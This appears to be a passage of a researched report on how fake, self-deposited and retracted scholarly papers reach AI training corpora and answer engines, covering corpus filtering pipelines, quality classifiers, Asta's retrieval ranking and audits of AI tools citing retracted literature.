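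DataCite's *What should I do if the resource that a DOI points to is retracted?* states that a DOI in the registered state is "no longer indexed anywhere". That can only be true of DataCite's own services. Other indexes harvested the record while it was public, and they don't need permission to keep it because Zenodo's terms normally let anyone reuse its metadata. An index that checks back regularly can detect the deletion and update its copy, but a metadata file downloaded last year won't change. Google Scholar kept counting citations from test papers after their preprint server had deleted them.

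Software Heritage, which archives public source code, describes the same problem with its mirrors in *Takedown notices on mirrors*. A removal from the main archive does not reach the mirrors automatically, because each mirror's operator has to review it under its own country's laws.

The Crimson Hexagonal Archive also survived on a blog, which held the full text of 993 deposits. On the day of the removal, Sharks put up a registry of the works, a machine-readable file linking the old DOIs to the new locations, and instructions welcoming AI crawlers. A month later, *External Reference and Public Measurement on the Zenodo GitHub Repository* (Lucente, 2026) relayed Sharks's claim that Google's AI Mode was presenting Lucente's own dispute with Zenodo as a major example of DOIs cut off from their content. If the claim is true, an AI system was repeating the depositors' side of a dispute in which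 Zenodo had published no reply.

Copying is also getting faster. *Zenodo performance* (Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge, 2026) attributes part of the site's slowness to crawlers, harvesters and AI-related systems that request its pages at high frequency. To reduce the load, Zenodo is preparing bulk downloads of its metadata. Anyone who downloads such a file will still have its records if Zenodo later removes them.

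## How scholarly documents enter pretraining data

AI developers also keep copies of papers that a repository has since removed, and they rarely check what has happened to a text since they collected it.

The leading AI companies don't publish their corpora. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the data behind Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 as non-public, and Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) write in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from open corpora, whose makers publish the text and explain how they chose it. Papers reach these corpora through either a general web crawl or a deliberately assembled collection.

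### From a web crawl to a training mix

Many open corpora start from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies part of the web and gives the copies away. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* explains that Common Crawl deliberately removes very little. It even keeps hate speech, because some researchers study it. This leaves whoever uses the data to decide what to filter out.

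The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind Semantic Scholar, has described in unusual detail how it selects training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the open language model of the same name, gives the number of web documents left after each selection step.

| Step | What the developers do | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Take 104 Common Crawl releases, up to December 2024, and extract the text | 252.6 billion |
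| Simple rules | Remove blocklisted sites, very short or long texts, repetitive texts and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Keep one copy of each identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Keep the most recently crawled version | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Cut long passages that recur across the corpus | 9.7 billion |
| Classification | Sort the texts into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality | 9.7 billion |
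| Mixing | Choose how much of each group to use | 3.15 billion |

The developers chose the mix by training many small models on different proportions of text and comparing their results on benchmark questions. They also repeated the texts with the highest quality scores. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and use the top 5% seven times. The quality score can therefore affect both whether a text is used in training and how often.

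None of these steps checks whether a text is true. Removing duplicates limits repetition, so if the Vasquez paper is on five websites, only one copy should remain. It works less well against mass-produced texts, because those that differ enough count as separate documents. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a corpus made from the PDFs in Common Crawl, reports that one of the largest sources was a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records. The company had expected to remove them as near-duplicates, but the horses' names and the descriptions of the races were probably too varied. Formulaic papers that change only the chemical and the disease could stay in a corpus for the same reason.

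A general crawl also favours short papers. Common Crawl stores only the beginning of a large file, up to 1 MiB until March 2025 and 5 MiB since then. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) compared the stored versions of 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl with the complete files. Common Crawl had truncated 23% of the documents, but these held 63% of the text, and two common extraction programs could recover only 1.4% and 11.4% of that text. Under the newer limit, documents with 30% of the text would still be truncated. A ten-page fake with one chart is therefore more likely to be stored in full than a long thesis full of microscope images. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million truncated PDFs again from their original addresses and got usable files for 137 million.

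### Collections of papers

Other developers start with existing collections of papers. S2ORC is Semantic Scholar's collection of open-access papers, and peS2o is a version cleaned up for training language models. peS2o has about 39 million documents, of which 8.3 million are full papers and the rest are titles with abstracts. According to *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023), a full paper must be in English, have a title and an abstract, date from after 1969, and contain at least 500 words and five paragraphs. A word-frequency test also screens out garbled text, but a paper written by a chatbot would easily meet all of these requirements.

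For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text that anyone may legally reuse, including papers from peS2o, PubMed Central and arXiv. They left out OpenAlex because they didn't trust its licence information, and they warned about "license laundering", which means passing on a copyrighted work under a false licence. The practice closely resembles credibility laundering, but the precautions they describe concern copyright, not peer review. A self-deposited paper in peS2o would qualify if it had a suitable licence.

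The Olmo models have moved away from peS2o. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 used 58.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from it, about 1.5% of the corpus. For Olmo 3, the institute collected 238 million PDFs with its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. It kept 108 million after removing spam, failed extractions, near-duplicates, private information, and files with a high share of tables or numbers. These PDFs supply 805 billion tokens, or 13.6% of the final mix.

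Not all of these PDFs are research papers, but scholarly text has become more prominent and is selected less strictly. A paper had to be in Semantic Scholar to get into peS2o, whereas the new crawler only had to find it. The Allen Institute for AI's data page, *Dolma 3 Pool*, also shows that the institute sorted web pages by topic and quality but PDFs only by topic, so PDFs that passed the first filters were not ranked by quality before the main stage of training.

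Other developers reuse these corpora. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the Italian documents in FinePDFs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines four existing sources and relies on the filters their makers already applied, apart from a few small additions. If those filters let a bad paper through, OPEN-1B may have been trained on it.

### How a quality classifier is trained

FineWeb-Edu, another Hugging Face corpus, consists of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. To train the classifier, the company had Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Scoring billions of pages this way would have cost too much, so the company used 410,000 of the scores to train a much smaller model to predict Llama 3's scores. It ran the smaller model on all of FineWeb, rounded each prediction to a whole number, and kept pages with a 3 or higher. This reduced the corpus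 from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

Hugging Face tested the small model on the remaining 50,000 pages, using Llama 3's own scores as the correct answers. The small model scored 82% on F1, a standard measure that penalises both missed pages and false alarms. This shows that it imitates Llama 3 fairly well, but the test did not check how good Llama 3's judgement was.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, used a simpler method. Its developers trained fastText, a fast text-sorting program, to tell good text from ordinary web pages, using about 200,000 examples of each. The good examples were instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They then used the program to score web pages by their resemblance to the good examples, and kept the top 10%.

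Developers use such classifiers because they work. In Hugging Face's test, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The DCLM team also tried selecting pages by PageRank, which rates a page by its incoming links. A model trained on the top 20% scored 26.1 on the team's main benchmark, slightly below the 27.5 scored without the filter. Links are a little like citations, so this result gave developers no reason to add measures of a source's standing.

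### A false paper that passes and a true note that fails

Suppose a laboratory tests the coating from the Vasquez paper and posts a short note online: "Coated 40 cells as described. No difference from uncoated cells after 500 cycles. Data attached." The Vasquez paper, by contrast, opens with a clear explanation of why batteries wear out. The scores below are invented, but the criteria are shortened from the educational prompt that Hugging Face published with FinePDFs.

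| Criterion, one point each | Vasquez paper | Laboratory's note |
|---|---|---|
| Some basic information on an educational topic | 1 | 1 |
| Some material that suits teaching, even if badly organised | 1 | 0 |
| A coherent introduction to key concepts | 1 | 0 |
| Similar to a good textbook chapter for schoolchildren | 0 | 0 |
| Outstanding for teaching in school | 0 | 0 |
| **Large model's score** | **3** | **1** |
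| Small classifier's prediction | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Rounded prediction | 3 | 1 |
| Decision with a threshold of 3 | Keep | Discard |

If the Vasquez paper reported that the coating made no difference, its score would probably be the same, because none of the criteria depends on the result.

A more technical version of the paper might fail. The FineWeb team prompted Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour pages like arXiv abstracts, and this would count against a dense fake as well as most real research. Filtering for the main FinePDFs corpus is far more lenient. For English PDFs, Hugging Face used a classifier only to remove spam and files falsely presented as free books, about 14% of the documents at that stage. The classifier scores documents from 0 to 5, and its instructions suggest a 3 for research papers. Hugging Face removed only those that scored below 1.

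A DCLM-style classifier could reject the laboratory's note for a different reason. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined odd results from such a classifier and suggested that it may have learned to rate news articles, and other text that doesn't read like an answer to a question, as low-quality.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much style affects the scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and ran three classifiers on both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' scores rose more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to just over 7% of the pages rose above the cutoff for inclusion.

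Some of those pages may have deserved their higher scores, since well-organised text is easier to learn from. But when Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students score 100 pages by the same criteria as the large model, the students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. Still, anyone who writes a paper with a chatbot gets an orderly, encyclopedic style without trying.

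A developer can also have texts rated for accuracy. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, describes a classifier trained on labels that reflect accuracy, clarity, grammar and depth. The model that assigns those labels may detect that a text contradicts common knowledge, but it can't determine from the text whether anyone ran the battery experiment.

### What the model never sees

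Most of a paper's signs of authority, real or false, disappear before training. Each peS2o record has the text, two dates, the name of the source collection, a version number and a Semantic Scholar ID. It has no field for the DOI, the journal, peer review or retraction. A developer could use the ID to look up some of these details, but the model trains on the text alone.

Crawled PDFs also lose information when developers clean them. The Olmo 3 developers removed web addresses from their PDFs, which probably included many DOIs written as links. Hugging Face removed headers, footers and watermarks that recur from page to page. Journals often print their title and volume number in these headers and footers. The same step may also delete the "RETRACTED" stamp that publishers tend to put on every page of a retracted article.

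If processing strips out journal titles, a hijacked journal's stolen title can't influence the model. But the title may already have helped the paper into an index, and from there into a collection like S2ORC. After that, only the paper's content distinguishes it from a reviewed one. Soldaini and Lo also removed the reference lists from full papers in peS2o, so an invented reference can't enter a model through those lists, but it can still enter through an in-text citation such as "Vasquez (2021)".

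A false date can do harm even when the model never sees it. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes models of scientific text in which the model for a given year is meant not to have learned from later papers. It uses papers from a March 2026 copy of S2ORC, dated by their publication year in Semantic Scholar. If Semantic Scholar indexed a fake paper from 2026 with a typed date of 2021, the fake would be included among the 2021 texts.

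Retractions often come too late to affect training data. The institute took its arXiv papers for Olmo 3 from Proof-Pile-2, a collection that stops in April 2023. OPEN-1B, published in September 2026, uses papers from the same collection. If an author withdrew one of those papers in 2024, the copy in the collection did not change. For web pages, Olmo 3 keeps the newest of several near-duplicates, which might help, provided the journal labelled the page as retracted before the last crawl.

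### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-known error to have passed from scholarly text into language models is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which arose by accident. Snoswell and colleagues traced it to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software used to digitise the journal read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

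Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 and some later models learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they learned it, because nobody outside the companies could search the training data. Continuing a snippet of an old paper is also an easy test, since a model could pass it by remembering the faulty scan and still never use the phrase when a user asks about microscopes. The 22 papers also don't show how often AI was responsible, since some authors may have made the translation error themselves.

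Newer extraction software can create errors of its own. Hugging Face found that, on about 0.1% of pages, the program it used on scanned documents wrote whole paragraphs when the page was blank or had only pictures. The invented passages always began with "The", so the company could find the candidates, check them with a second model, and drop the false ones. Errors without a shared pattern would be much harder to catch.

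Deleting every document that contains a known nonsense phrase is easy, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles explaining the mistake.

### AI crawlers at repositories

Repositories can see bots collecting their files in large numbers. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports on a survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR). Sixty-six repositories responded, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* reports that about 90% of them had frequent visits from aggressive bots, often every week, and that the visits caused slowdowns and outages.

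The survey is weaker evidence about training data than its subject suggests. Repositories with bot trouble were probably more likely to answer. Many bots also disguise themselves by changing the name they send with each request, so a repository often can't tell who is visiting or why. Knowledgespeak reports only that the bots were "often assumed" to be collecting text for generative AI. Even if they were, a developer might later filter out most of the text they collected.

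COAR (2025) found that some institutions had blocked all automated visitors, including the indexes and aggregators that help people find papers. The Olmo 3 crawler is easy to refuse because it identifies itself and obeys a site's instructions about what it may copy, but disguised bots are harder to refuse. COAR later concluded that there is no "silver bullet", in guidance that Goldenberg-Hart passed on to libraries in *Dealing with AI Bots*.

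### How much of it is in the corpora

Nobody seems to have published a count of self-deposits, predatory articles or retracted papers in any of these corpora. The closest available data is Hugging Face's list of the 100 largest sources in FinePDFs. The English sources include arXiv and the publishers MDPI, Copernicus and APS, but file-hosting services like Amazon's S3 are near the top. An address at a hosting service does not show who published the file, so even a rough count by publisher is difficult.

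Retraction Watch's database had about 63,000 entries in January 2026. Even if all of those papers were in peS2o, they would make up 0.16% of its documents. A share that small would hardly affect a model's general abilities, but it could matter for a narrow subject with few other papers. Deliberate poisoning can also work with very few documents.

The 1,655 fake Zenodo records are probably not in any of the corpora described here, because nearly all of them appeared after the crawls for Olmo 3 and FinePDFs, and Semantic Scholar had not indexed them. Copies on the false journals' own websites could be older. Companies that don't publish their corpora may have collected the Zenodo records or those copies.

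### What developers could do at this stage

Removing retracted papers would be easy where a corpus keeps identifiers. A developer could match the Semantic Scholar IDs in peS2o to DOIs, check those against Retraction Watch's database, and lose at most a fraction of a percent of the text. Finding retracted papers among crawled PDFs would be harder because the developer would first have to identify the paper in each file. Neither method would catch the Vasquez paper, because it has not been retracted.

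The Olmo 3 developers already block a list of known spam sites, and they could add the addresses of known hijacked journals to it.

A developer could also label each document's source by adding a line before it in the training text, such as "journal article, peer-reviewed, retracted 2024" or "repository upload, no known review". The model might then learn to associate certain kinds of claims with certain kinds of sources. This would keep unreviewed papers, many of which are sound, in the training data. But labels copied from repository records could be wrong, since whoever uploaded the Vasquez paper could have chosen "journal article". Labels alone also would not teach a model that one source is more reliable than another; something else in training would have to do that. The descriptions of these corpora include no measurements of whether labeling sources or removing retracted papers makes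 a model less likely to repeat false claims.

Some developers have a language model score papers before training on them. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) rated arXiv papers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as technical soundness, evidence and writing, and kept the roughly 356,000 that scored at least 8 for one stage of training. These criteria are more relevant than suitability for schoolchildren. They should catch papers whose conclusions don't follow from their data, but a fabricated experiment with consistent numbers could still score well.

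The benchmarks developers use give them little reason to try any of this. Hugging Face tested a classifier that gave its highest scores to advanced research and expert analysis, and the resulting model was almost indistinguishable from one trained without it. The company suggested that this might be because none of its benchmarks tests graduate-level knowledge. When the DCLM team replaced a third of its well-filtered web text with material from Wikipedia, books, arXiv and other established sources, the model's score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. A developer who removed every retracted paper would probably see no change on such tests, and would have to ask the model about the retracted claims to find out whether the removal had worked.

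## How answer engines find and choose scholarly sources

A language model's training data cannot include retractions made after the data was collected. An answer engine could find them, because it searches for sources after the user asks a question. Whether it does depends on how its developers built the search. Few developers describe this in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI has done so for its research assistant, Asta.

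### From a question to a report in Asta

Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) described the system in *Ai2 Scholar QA* and released its code when it was still a separate product. The institute made it part of Asta in August 2025. Suppose a user asks, "Does a cheap coating make batteries last longer?"

A language model first rewrites the question as keywords and as a paraphrase for a search by meaning. It also picks out any limits the user mentioned, such as a range of years, a field or a journal.

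The keywords go to Semantic Scholar's search of about 108 million abstracts, which returns up to 20 abstracts. The paraphrase goes to a full-text index of more than 12 million open-access papers, split into passages of up to 480 tokens. It returns up to 256 passages, ranked by similarity in both meaning and wording.

A slower model, called a re-ranker, then processes the question and each passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. Asta keeps the best 50 passages. For each remaining paper, a language model copies the sentences that help answer the question, and drops the paper if there are none. It then plans the report, assigns the quotations to sections and writes the sections one after another, with a citation for each claim. If a section has no quotations, the model writes it from what it learned in training and marks the text "LLM Memory". The whole process took two and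 a half minutes on average.

Asta can also cite papers that neither search found. When a quotation mentions another paper, the writing model may receive that paper's abstract and cite it too. This helps Asta include older work that a field builds on. The invented Vasquez paper could therefore get into a report because a well-ranked article cites it, even if its own text ranked badly. A planted citation might have this effect as well as raising the paper's citation count.

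*OpenScholar* (2024) describes an earlier system than Asta, also with a public design. The system searches 237 million passages from 45 million open-access papers and has the model revise its draft in response to written feedback.

### How a self-deposit can outrank a better paper

The first ranking of full-text passages uses this formula:

Score = 0.6 × S + 0.4 × K

S measures how similar the question and the passage are in meaning. The system turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. K measures shared wording. It comes from BM25, a standard search formula that gives a passage points for containing the words of the question, with more points for rarer words. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so Asta rescales them:

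K = (b − lowest b) / (highest b − lowest b)

Here b is the passage's BM25 score, so the passage with the most similar wording gets a K of 1 and the one with the least similar wording gets 0. The numbers below are invented.

| Passage | S | b | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez paper: "This cheap coating makes batteries last twice as long." | 0.82 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.892 |
| Reviewed study: "A surface coating improved capacity retention in lithium-ion batteries." | 0.84 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.704 |
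| Report on recycling: "Plants recover cobalt from old batteries." | 0.61 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.366 |

The reviewed study is slightly closer to the question in meaning, but it ranks lower because it uses "capacity retention" where the user wrote "last longer". The difference in S is worth 0.012 points and the difference in K is worth 0.2. Wording can decide the order despite its smaller weight because rescaling spreads the wording scores over the whole range from 0 to 1, while several good passages on one topic may have almost the same S.

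Anyone who can guess how people will phrase a question can put those words in a title and abstract. In Asta, the first model may counter this by rewriting the question in technical terms, which would help the reviewed study, and the re-ranker may match "capacity retention" to the user's question. But both passages would probably be among the top 50 anyway, so the writing model would receive both. The order matters most on a popular subject, where hundreds of passages compete.

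### What the ranking leaves out

The formula has no term for journal, citations or retraction, and the re-ranker's score reflects only relevance. A journal's name matters only if the user asks for it. Singh and colleagues report one user's complaint that the articles were "not from top journals".

Citations may have some influence through Asta's abstract search. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) quotes a description of Semantic Scholar as favouring exact title matches and recent, highly cited papers. This search supplies at most 20 of the roughly 276 texts Asta starts with.

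A search can find a paywalled paper through its abstract, but the passage index covers only open-access papers. A self-deposit is free to read, so if Semantic Scholar has collected its full text, a search can match any of its paragraphs. This gives it more chances to be selected than a paywalled paper, even one that is much better.

The largest obstacle for a fake is therefore getting into Semantic Scholar. As of May 2026, none of the 1,655 suspect Zenodo records was in Semantic Scholar, so Asta could not have found them there.

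Singh and colleagues tuned the search with the same emphasis on relevance. They had GPT-4 Turbo label passages for 500 test questions and told it to accept a passage if any part was relevant. Their comparison of finished reports included checking whether the cited text supported each claim. Asta's predecessor scored 48.1 on that measure, about twice as high as some competitors. This check is useful because an answer engine can misquote a good paper. But a report that accurately repeats the Vasquez paper's false claim would also receive full credit for that citation.

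### The same question, different citations

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put ten questions about research evaluation to Asta on 29 October 2025 and again on 2 November, using the same computer and settings. For one question, 21 of the 22 papers cited in the first report appeared in the second. For another, only 13 of 38 did.

In half of the searches, the report cited more papers than Asta had listed as relevant. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect that Asta goes through hidden selection steps while writing the report. A simpler explanation for at least some of the extra papers is that Asta, according to its published design, can cite works mentioned in the passages it quotes. The design doesn't explain why Asta's choice of papers changes so much within four days. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, and in four cases Asta also assigned the question to slightly different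 fields.

A single test of an answer engine can miss a bad source that another user would see an hour later, or it can make a rare mistake look typical.

A paper doesn't have to be widely cited for an answer engine to choose it. Of the 262 references in the first round, 56 had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. This is good for new research and small fields, but it also means an engine can choose a self-deposited paper that nobody has cited.

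### Engines that search the whole web

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't publish a comparable account of how their general answer engines choose sources, so outsiders have to ask the engines questions and examine the links they return.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, submitted each of 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the websites ordinary users see. They collected 26,266 different cited pages, could read the text of 19,154, and ran that text through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Of those 19,154 pages, Pangram classed 3,056, or 16%, as AI-generated.

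The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Dividing the counts in the study gives slightly different percentages for some engines, but the order is the same.

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector before using it. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. On 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated news, it missed 31%, although humans could have written a few of those articles. If it missed the same share everywhere and raised no false alarms, the true figure would be about 23%.

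The result is less informative about scholarship, because text from a chatbot can be accurate and researchers may use AI to correct their English. The journal sites also had lower rates than average. Pangram flagged 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central (4%) and 12 of 144 from the publisher Frontiers (8%) as AI-generated. The great majority of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites.

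The audit also left out PDFs, the usual format for self-deposits, and Allaham and Diakopoulos could not read about 1,000 of them. They did not check who had reviewed a document, so they counted an article in a predatory journal as an ordinary human source if a person had written it.

Research papers are a large part of what general engines cite. In the study, PubMed Central was the second most cited site, after Wikipedia, and ScienceDirect, Elsevier's journal platform, was third. ResearchGate was also in the top 25. The study counts PubMed Central and PubMed as government sites, and the two make up nearly half of the government citations in that group. Many of those links lead to individual journal articles, so the category totals alone could make the engines seem to rely more on official advice than they do.

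A cited page may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare statements with the pages cited for them, and found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. The model's judgements agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Retracted papers as a test

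To test whether an engine checks its sources, researchers need documents that are known to be bad. Retracted papers are convenient because a public database lists them, so researchers don't have to judge quality themselves. They are also an easy test for an engine, because a retracted paper has an official warning that a program can look up, whereas the Vasquez paper has none.

The broadest comparison is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues published in May 2026. They chose 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited ones and the five most recently retracted, and tested free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. For each article they asked five questions:

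1. Give an overview of publications on these keywords.
2. Name relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise this article, given its title and authors.
4. Is the article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

A tool handled an article correctly only if it got all five right. Vague warnings, such as calling a retracted article "controversial", counted as wrong.

| Tool | Articles handled correctly (of 15) | Retracted articles in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
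|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

With only 15 articles, the difference between 8 and 7 is not meaningful, but the larger gap between the general chatbots and the last three tools, which are made for research, needs an explanation. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools use databases that are seldom updated. The choice of articles may also have favoured the chatbots. The ten most cited retracted papers include Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study of autism, whose retraction was worldwide news. A chatbot could have information about the retraction from its training data or find it in a newspaper, while a tool that searches only papers might miss it.

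In the overview column, a tool passed if it didn't mention the retracted article, so a pass could mean that it had recognised the retraction, had no copy of the article or had selected other papers. Labenbacher and colleagues later ran a comparison with articles that had not been retracted, and the tools found up to 90% of them, but this comparison used newer versions of the tools.

Labenbacher and colleagues separately assessed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals. According to the trial's preprint, the tool handled 2 of 13 articles correctly.

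MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes an informal test in June 2025 in which four tools were asked questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Asta's predecessor to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to 5. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

The companies' replies help explain these results. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted. The Allen Institute for AI said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers, which fits the design that Singh and colleagues published. Consensus admitted that until recently it had lacked good retraction data. It had since added existing data from publishers, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the test was repeated in August, it cited 5 of the 21 papers, down from 18 about two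 months earlier.

The questions came from a study in which Weikuan Gu's team put them to ChatGPT running GPT-4o. According to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues write that the same study found unacknowledged use of retracted papers in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with five cases.

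Some answers include a warning about a retraction even when the tool doesn't check for one. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay reports trying eight tools on a well-publicised retracted paper about mentoring in science. Answers from several of them, including Asta's predecessor, mentioned the retraction. Other papers and web pages discuss that case, so a search can return the criticism along with the paper, but most retractions get no such attention.

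Like the study by Gu's team, *AI misuse of retracted literature* covered a single field. It put one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles to three chatbots. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted article 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. According to the study, ChatGPT was best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to find the retracted articles, not necessarily greater care.

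### Why a model's memory can't replace a lookup

Language models can't be relied on to remember which papers were retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, they answered that the article had not been retracted. Even when they were right, the reason they gave was often wrong.

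They rarely made the opposite mistake. When they had the full text, they made only 55 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. Konradin Metze and colleagues got a very different result when they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Of these publications, 100 were by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, but only about 4.5% of papers by other researchers called J. Boldt.

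Thelwall asked about one article at a time, whereas Metze's team asked which items on a list had been retracted, a question that implies some had. The higher rate for Boldt's own papers suggests that the chatbots' answers were partly guesses based on his reputation. Such guesses would be unfair to his co-authors and would miss an invented author with no reputation.

### Few audits of preprints and predatory journals

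No published audit appears to have counted predatory or hijacked journals in the answers of AI engines.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a list of the works that Asta cites most often, which gives some indirect data on preprints. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa downloaded it in October 2025, when it covered about 4 million citations of 2.1 million publications. arXiv was the most cited venue, with 53,903 publications, and bioRxiv had 11,006. Together they made up about 3% of the cited works. That figure doesn't show how much unreviewed work Asta cites, because it leaves out other preprint servers and includes many preprints that later went through peer review at a journal, which the list doesn't separate from the rest.

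Anyone auditing AI answers for citations to predatory journals would have to choose among lists of such journals that contradict each other. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) looked for these journals in the references of arXiv papers, not in AI answers. It found that some lists of predatory journals had ten times as much support from other lists as others did. It concludes that a single percentage of predatory references would be misleading without that context.

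A retrieval system can avoid inventing evidence when nobody has published any. When a writer for McGill University asked Consensus about "venous vitreous adenoma", a disease the writer had made up, it found no relevant papers. But nobody had uploaded a paper on the disease, so the test did not show whether Consensus would have cited a fake one.

### Retraction checks

The simplest way for an answer engine to avoid citing retracted papers is to look up each paper's status first. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers from a list of those retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex had records for 397 and marked 392 of them as retracted, so an engine that checked OpenAlex would have caught nearly all of the sampled papers. The sample doesn't show how quickly OpenAlex picks up new retractions.

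The same study shows why Asta in particular would benefit. It searched for 38,422 retracted papers in the training corpus peS2o and estimated that about 12,200 were there. Asta's passage index and peS2o both come from S2ORC, so the index probably also contains many retracted papers.

Even a perfect lookup would miss some copies, because authors post papers on personal websites and preprint servers, where a copy may have a different DOI or none. Tay notes that when a user uploads a PDF to a chatbot, the chatbot may read the file without searching for anything. Publishers also label problems inconsistently, with terms such as "correction", "expression of concern" and "retracted". Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, says that its database is not comprehensive.

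When a research tool finds that a paper has been retracted, Labenbacher and colleagues think it should leave the paper out or clearly mark it. For general chatbots they prefer a warning, since a user may be asking about the history of a fraud. For example, an answer about why Wakefield's paper was retracted would be worse if it left the paper out.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that would let developers compare their systems:

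R = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

An answer that cites 25 papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.96. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checks for them could average about 0.998 on ordinary questions. The paper therefore recommends using the score mainly on disputed subjects and in fields with a lot of fraud. But the score counts every unretracted paper as sound, so adding the Vasquez paper to the 25 would raise it from 0.960 to 0.962.

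### Allowlists, ranking and labels

An engine could restrict itself to journals on an allowlist. *Aletheia-Probe* (2026) describes an open-source program that could help, because it combines several lists of approved and predatory journals and can run inside other software. Like a selective index, an allowlist would stop most self-deposits but still admit some paper-mill articles and hijacked journals. It would also exclude every preprint, including those on arXiv, the venue Asta cites most.

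A developer could rank unreviewed papers lower instead of excluding them. In the battery example, the Vasquez paper leads the reviewed study by 0.188 points. A bonus of 0.2 for peer review would reverse the order and leave both papers in the search, but it would also push down the laboratory's honest note that the coating had no effect. A bonus for citations would be worse, since it would reward people who buy them and penalise new papers.

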